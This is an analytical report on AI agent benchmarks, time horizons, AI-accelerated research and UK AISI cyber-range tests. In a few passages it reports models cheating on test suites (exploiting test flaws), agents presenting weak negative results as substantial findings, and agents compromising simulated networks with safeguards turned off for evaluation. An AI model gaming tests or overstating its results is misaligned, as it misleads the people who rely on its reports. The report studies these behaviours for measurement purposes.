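A 270-hour horizon is nearly four times as long as a 71-hour one, but the success rates they imply on 16-hour tasks differ by only 14 percentage points. In a suite with ten such tasks, the choice between the two estimates would depend on one or two results. Tasks of several hundred hours would make the two easy to tell apart, but METR's suite had none.

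The rule for counting cheating moves the horizon by about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol falls slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier. This rule is the fairest for a user who needs the work done, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, because it removes likely failures from the average. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model finds flaws in tests as much as how well it programs.

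The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR could already no longer measure Opus 4.6 accurately, and that adding longer tasks would be easy. Someone from METR's side replied that long tasks are hard to make and that money is only part of the difficulty. METR did add some longer tasks in its November 2026 update.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, which METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, has much longer tasks. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI bases its public ranking on the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, with three runs per task.

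In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks, a range that adds three doublings of uncertainty to any time horizon based on the task. Evaluators of other coding tests often limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at 4% of its eventual cost, and Opus 4.7 would have failed. The 19-day run in the article's title cost $2,600.

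Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, at the benchmark's full release in mid-2026, but every model failed the most complex programs. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. This is good evidence that agents improved on long coding tasks in a year when SWE-bench Verified scores had begun to flatten.

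MirrorCode's target programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised programs and found that models rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results, but it may have raised some scores. Rebuilding a program is also easier to specify than most software work, because the original defines the correct answer in every case. METR replied in *You're gonna need a bigger boat* that MirrorCode was less representative than METR's other tasks, and that models had partly saturated it during its development.

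### What harder tests reveal

The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench has also needed harder versions. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1, compared with 88.0% for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The difference was smaller than the effect of the harness, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in OpenAI's comparison and 82.7% in Anthropic's. On version 4.0, Sol scored 37.3%, according to an OpenAI table that Vellum, an AI software company, reproduced. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 57.9% in September. Version 2.1 could not have shown a gain of about 20 points, because Sol was already within about 11 points of the maximum.

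On a different coding test, DeepSWE v1.1, Astra scored 74.1%, barely above Sol's 72.7%. The test has only 113 tasks, so the gap is less than two tasks, and chance alone could shift each score by about 8 points. Vellum reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5 all scored between about 74% and 75%. Such close results from four companies may mean that the remaining tasks are either very hard or faulty.

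Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a harder version of its benchmark in October. In the first version, maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws tasks from more projects, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

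| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

All six models scored within 8 points of one another on the old version, but their scores span 22 points on the new one, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. The old version was a poor measure of which models could handle larger changes, even though it was not saturated in the usual sense, with a best score of only 55%. The lower scores on the new version don't mean that the models got worse. Cognition sells a coding agent and says that agentic software engineering is far from solved, so it may prefer tests that leave room for improvement.

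### The newest scores

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Both did better than their predecessors at general professional work but hardly improved at coding. The table compares each model with its predecessor. The first three rows are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with costs from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The other rows are OpenAI's own claims.

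| Test | Model | Change in score | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | Astra | None | – |
| Coding Agent Index | Sol | −3 | – |
| Intelligence Index | Astra | +5 | $6.24 to $4.00 per task |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional assignments) | Astra | +5.2 | Less than a third |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | Astra | +9 | Less than a third |
| GDPval v2 (OpenAI's internal test of office work) | Astra | +6.2 | 22% fewer output tokens |

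Sol's coding score fell mostly because it got worse at explaining code, not at writing it. The Coding Agent Index is the plain average of three benchmarks, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists as Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and a set of technical questions. Sol lost 14 points on the questions because it omitted key facts more often. That alone would have lowered the index by almost 5 points. The index fell by less than that, so Sol's scores on the two tests of practical work must have risen by a combined total of about 5 points.

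Astra's flat score is harder to dismiss. Both versions of Astra ran in the same harness at the highest reasoning setting, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for attempts that cheat. The practical tests are new, and the best models score far below full marks. OpenAI also says Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task. Prices are a rough guide to compute, but this suggests that OpenAI currently gains very little coding ability on that test from a larger, more expensive model.

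The previous generation was more encouraging. GPT-6 Astra gained 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and scored 2 points higher than Sol on the September version of the Coding Agent Index while using a third of the tokens. Other companies were still improving in the autumn, when Mynavi News reported that Fable 5.2 had passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model would gain about 3 points in that time, which a few noisy coding tests could easily miss. The results are consistent with a pause in OpenAI's coding progress at the highest setting while the cost of a given result kept falling. These results are too few to show that coding progress has slowed across the industry.

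Comparisons between companies need the same care. OpenAI says Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but it compared Astra's score on 122 tasks with Fable's on 113. IBTimes UK reports that the ranking had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable. Those nine are 7% of the test, enough to noticeably change the size of the lead.

Tests of hacking skill have also saturated quickly. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into its hardest simulated network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

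### Telling a real plateau from a measurement one

When scores stop rising, a few checks can help show whether the models or the test have reached a limit.

| Check | If the test is the limit | If the models are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Have engineers read the tasks that the best models fail | Many tasks are faulty | Nearly all tasks are sound |
| Raise the token budget and allow more submissions | Scores rise | Scores stay flat |
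| Run the same models on a harder test with hidden tasks | Newer models pull ahead again | Newer models do no better |
| Use one harness and one rule for cheating throughout | The flat trend disappears | The flat trend remains |
| Compare several developers over several releases | Only one developer's scores are flat | All developers' scores are flat |

The first check matters most when scores are high, and the second matters most for long tasks. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops, and it is working on minimum budgets that would show whether a model's performance has levelled off. A flat curve under a larger budget shows only that more inference compute does not help that model. A model with more training might still do better, so the third and fifth checks are also needed.

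In early 2026, SWE-bench Verified clearly fails the first check, since engineers found faults in most of the problems they examined. It also fails the third, because models that scored nearly the same on old tests differed widely on newer ones. The slow rise in scores from 74.9% to 80.9% is therefore poor evidence of diminishing returns to compute.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the third and fourth checks point toward a real pause, since the coding tests were new and the harness was the same, but the fifth does not, because Anthropic's models were still gaining. Engineers may also find faults in the newer tests, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro within months of OpenAI recommending it. The evidence that coding progress has slowed would be much stronger if two or three more releases, from more than one company, showed no gain on tasks that engineers had checked.

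## Whether the gains reach real software and research work

Benchmark tasks come with a clear description and a program that checks the answer, while company work often has neither and usually has to be reviewed by colleagues before anyone can use it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers published records of company work. Agents did far more of this work than a year earlier, but the gains were smaller and less even than benchmark scores suggest.

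### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish research tasks for its staff without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI explained how it estimated success. It used an AI agent to classify how each task had ended, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. According to Naam, the November report used an updated method. In both reports, OpenAI was measuring its own agents on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

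Leaving out uncertain outcomes can bias the result in either direction. If 30% of tasks had unclear outcomes and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another caveat from OpenAI, that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. That effect could be large, because success varies so much with the kind of work:

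| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the August to October rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the rates for technical questions and environments. If a team split its requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, the average success rate would be 52%. With the same model, it would be 63% if 70% of the requests were for monitoring.

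Agents' low success rate at building environments matters most for scaling. New environments improve RL training more than new tasks or repeated attempts do, according to He, Chen and colleagues. Agents that fail at most of this work can't yet relieve the shortage of environments on their own, although they may help the people who build them.

Most of the important ideas still come from people. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models.

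OpenAI's staff nonetheless value the agents highly. A survey asked 101 people in its research organisation about hypothetical trades. The median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep using frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A team whose compute grows fivefold a year would make up a 30% loss in under three months, so the agents were worth at least about three months' growth in compute to these researchers.

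### Naam's reading of the same work

Naam had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the September data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their time horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July's was no better than the average. An agent would have to complete many tasks in a row to do research alone. If it succeeded at each one 86% of the time and its failures were independent, it would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time.

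Both readings can be right. METR's logistic formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness β, so OpenAI's two success rates for a given month are enough to estimate both. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

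The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than the four months often quoted for benchmarks. The 80% horizon barely changed. This suggests that agents became much better at tasks they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones.

The calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month and the 80% horizon lies well outside the range they cover. Still, Naam's own estimate from the November data is also 16 minutes. He adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so OpenAI's unadjusted figure is lower. His estimate for Google, which published similar data for a single period, is about nine minutes.

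Naam calculates that the 80% horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. Part of this gap comes from how METR times tasks. It records how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves more than a threefold gap, perhaps because benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can grade, while real requests are often vague.

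How useful these gains are depends on how reliable the user needs an agent to be. A researcher who checks each result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time. A company that wants agents to work unsupervised for days needs much higher reliability, and OpenAI's data show little progress there.

### A company that doubled its merged code

The best evidence on ordinary software work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting tokens, so the researchers regard its gains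 as an upper bound for the industry.

Early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of AI. The researchers used the tools' logs to identify when each developer started using AI, and compared that person's monthly output before and after. They subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. This method removes fixed differences between people, but developers still chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

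The company approached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. It doubled only after about nine months. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the gain was 1.5-fold. Longer working hours are an unlikely explanation, since extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

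The study can't show how much of the gain came from better models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but the logs did not record which model a developer used, and the researchers could not separate their effects. Developers were also learning to use the tools during that time. The gains were concentrated in newer code repositories and barely present in old ones, so the state of a company's code affects how much it gains from a better model.

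He and colleagues summarise other studies, whose results vary widely. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. The largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that AI slowed them down by 19%. Among 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, each produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks of heaviest AI use.

### Where the extra code piles up

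At the company that doubled its output, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and automated tools soon reviewed a larger share of pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed or fixed stayed flat, so the study found no sign of worse code, although some problems may appear only after the study period.

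Code review is changing at AI developers too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. Human colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests without these traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. The review rate was much lower for a group the paper calls fleet operators, and fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code on all kinds of pull requests.

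Demirer and colleagues likewise found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. This suggests that the bottleneck comes after the code is written, when people review it, test it, combine it with other changes and decide what to ship.

A standard formula for speeding up part of a process, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much such a bottleneck can matter:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

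In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code took half of a project's time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. As coding time approaches zero, better agents would help mainly by taking over the other half of the work.

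### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. It used the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data or online. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processor time for experiments and access to the web to produce a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

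The main agent, running Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. A companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive. The agents dropped those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

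Both agents had put their papers through dozens of rounds of AI review, and the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

More inference compute would probably not have saved these projects, since both agents used less than half of their $3,000 and stopped with hours left. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Their evidence is limited, because they tested only two research questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the results fit OpenAI's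 data, in which agents do best on well-defined tasks and people still supply most of the ideas.

### Whether AI-assisted research can offset diminishing returns

Even if agents can't do research alone, they may speed it up enough to make up for slower growth in compute. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means doing the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that, in the same data, AI helped with or led more than 90% of the work but completed no tasks with full autonomy.

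AI was leading more of the work, but it had not clearly doubled the pace of research. In a public report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's reviewers also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

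Mowshowitz reports that later estimates, based on benchmark scores, rose from at least 1.5-fold in Anthropic's September documentation for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7-fold for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9-fold in METR's November estimate. Part of the last increase came from adding models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't necessarily produce an equal gain for the whole company.

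Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model how AI progress feeds back into AI research. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Better AI might raise research output, for example, and more research output might improve AI. Whether the loop speeds up progress depends on the product of its elasticities. In the simplest case, with a single loop whose product is φ, each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further φ%, then φ²%, and so on. If φ is below 1, the sum is finite:

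total gain = 1 + φ + φ² + … = 1 / (1 − φ)

If φ is 0.5, AI progress would settle at twice the pace it would have without the loop. If φ is 1 or more, the loop's effects would add up without limit and progress would keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation from existing data puts the loops below 1, though they are apparently getting stronger.

Naam estimated in October that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means φ, his estimate puts φ at 0.1 to 0.2, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25. He accepts that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. METR's later estimates for Anthropic, shown in the table, imply a stronger loop. The last column gives the factor by which φ would have to grow to reach 1.

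| Overall speed-up | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace with AI's help alone | Implied φ | Factor needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 80% | 1.72-fold | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 1.9-fold | 50% | 1.45-fold | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.9-fold | 20% | 1.18-fold | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 1.4-fold | 80% | 1.32-fold | 0.24 | 4.1 |

The first row uses METR's central estimates, and the last uses its result when it included models from all developers. Naam's range matches only the third row, in which AI caused a small part of the speed-up. This fits his view that much of the speed-up came from heavier spending and Anthropic's efforts to catch up with its rivals. The arithmetic also assumes that the loop has reached a steady state. If AI's contribution is still growing, as METR believes, one year's speed-up is an unreliable guide to φ.

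A loop well below the threshold could still offset a slowdown in compute growth. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of compute. A lasting 1.72-fold boost from AI would therefore let compute growth fall from fivefold to about 2.5-fold a year while keeping progress at its pre-boost pace. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing at roughly that lower rate. With a 1.18-fold boost, compute would still have to grow about 3.9-fold a year. Either boost might shrink if compute became scarce.

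METR's 1.9-fold estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that AI could improve at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. The rejected papers and the flat 80% horizon at OpenAI make this more plausible. A company's benchmark scores could then keep rising through a slowdown in compute, while its agents improved much more slowly at choosing research questions and judging results.

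## How compute affects what AI agents can do in cyber tests

An agent attacking a simulated computer system quickly finds out whether a step has worked, so cyber security is a good field for testing the effect of extra compute. AISI thinks extra inference compute helps most where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cyber and mathematics. It has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, recently with budgets of 2.5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. It runs several generations of models at the same budget, and the same models at several budgets, which helps separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more tokens.

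### Short tasks and cyber ranges

One of AISI's two kinds of test is the narrow task, which tests a single skill, such as finding a weakness in a program, in a small self-contained set-up. Many narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, of the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons over time, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten.

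A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a long chain of steps on its own. The Last Ones imitates a small company network with about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to gaining full control. Cooling Tower imitates the control system of an industrial plant and has seven steps. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so even a failed run shows how far the agent got. In both ranges, the designers planted the weaknesses, the agent starts with network access, and no one defends the network.

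AISI's cyber time horizons come only from the narrow tasks, because two ranges are too few to fit a trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are expert estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success with 2.5 million tokens per task.

### Seven models on two ranges

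In March 2026, AISI published *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Progress through the attack scenarios rose in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens used, with no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

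Newer models also completed more steps with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run at any token budget reached step 22. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

The 59% is a relative gain. Opus 4.6 later averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens, about 60% more than its 9.8 steps with 10 million. The tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps. If further tenfold increases each added the same number, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. AISI reports that a 100-million-token run with this model cost roughly $85, so a 38-billion-token run would cost about $32,000 at the same price per token.

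Even that is probably too optimistic, because the later steps are harder. AISI estimated in March that an expert would need about 6 of the 14 total hours for the first 22 steps. That is about 16 minutes per step, compared with 48 minutes for each of the last ten. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours, so these times are rough.

### From partial progress to completion

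In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, had the same limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when it reached that limit.

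The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Success rates from ten attempts are rough, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the newer Mythos Preview may not have been much more reliable than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before.

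Completing The Last Ones took both a strong model and a large token budget. Mythos Preview would presumably have failed with the 10 million tokens used in many of the older comparisons, since completing the test took at least 30 million. But Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average with 100 million.

The leading models were already close on short tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates on advanced tasks at that level of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error.

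### What a larger budget costs

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, then reran some of their private tasks with much higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A later study of seven benchmarks by McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on short hacking challenges.

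At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. The expense came mainly from the number of runs, since a reliable result requires several attempts at each of many tasks.

Irregular proposed judging the economics of cyber tasks by cost per success, or cost per finished task. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs almost always fail. It rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens on average with the smaller budget and 167 million with the larger. Successful runs stop early, so the true gap is smaller. A large budget can therefore show what a model is able to do even when it makes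 each success more expensive.

### How the budget changes the trend

AISI has shortened its estimate of the doubling time as new models have appeared. For comparison, Lyptus Research made its own estimate by testing ten security professionals and using METR's method, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time for software from METR's data.

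| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks, 80% horizon | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not say whether they were part of a new, faster trend or a single jump.

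AISI's estimates in the table use a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but lowers the scores. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper.

The trend became steeper with a bigger budget because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. If every model's horizon had lengthened sevenfold, the whole line would have moved up and the doubling time would have stayed the same. If the trend became 60% steeper, for example, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to 2.9 months, and yearly growth would rise from 5.9-fold to 17-fold. At those rates, a budget increase that now lengthens the horizon sevenfold would have lengthened it only about 2.4-fold a year earlier. The periods behind the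 two figures don't match exactly, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI said in its earlier post that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate depends partly on its statistical method, a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from reaching extreme values when an agent solves nearly every task.

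Even at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about two hours at the same budget. This may be partly because the curve covers the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks can lower the horizon. The time a task takes an expert is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for an agent, and both estimates rest on too few long tasks.

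### Zero Energy

By the autumn, AISI had a much harder range, a simulated company network described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. It has separate corporate, management and research areas. To succeed, an agent had to gain administrative control of the research area, and it was given this objective but no hints.

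Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
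|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability on this range, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

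CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept revising them upward. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The conditions of the test made the task easier than a real attack in several ways, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists most of them:

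| Condition in the test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Public versions of the models have safeguards against such work |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents | A security team might notice and stop an attack that lasts 15 hours |
| A router error gave the agents access to internal services from the start, though no login details | An outsider would first have to get into the network |
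| One set of Windows protections was off, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines | Organisations that use it would be harder targets |
| The machines had security updates from before September 2026 | Well-maintained systems would have newer fixes |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems | Most organisations differ in ways that could make an attack harder or easier |
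| The goal was narrow | Gaining control of one area is only part of what a real attacker would need to do |

The router error is the most important flaw in the design. The agents started from an assumed compromise, as if someone had already broken in, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could get into a company from outside. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that this starting position was unintended. The next version will test agents from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. AISI also ran the tests without internet access.

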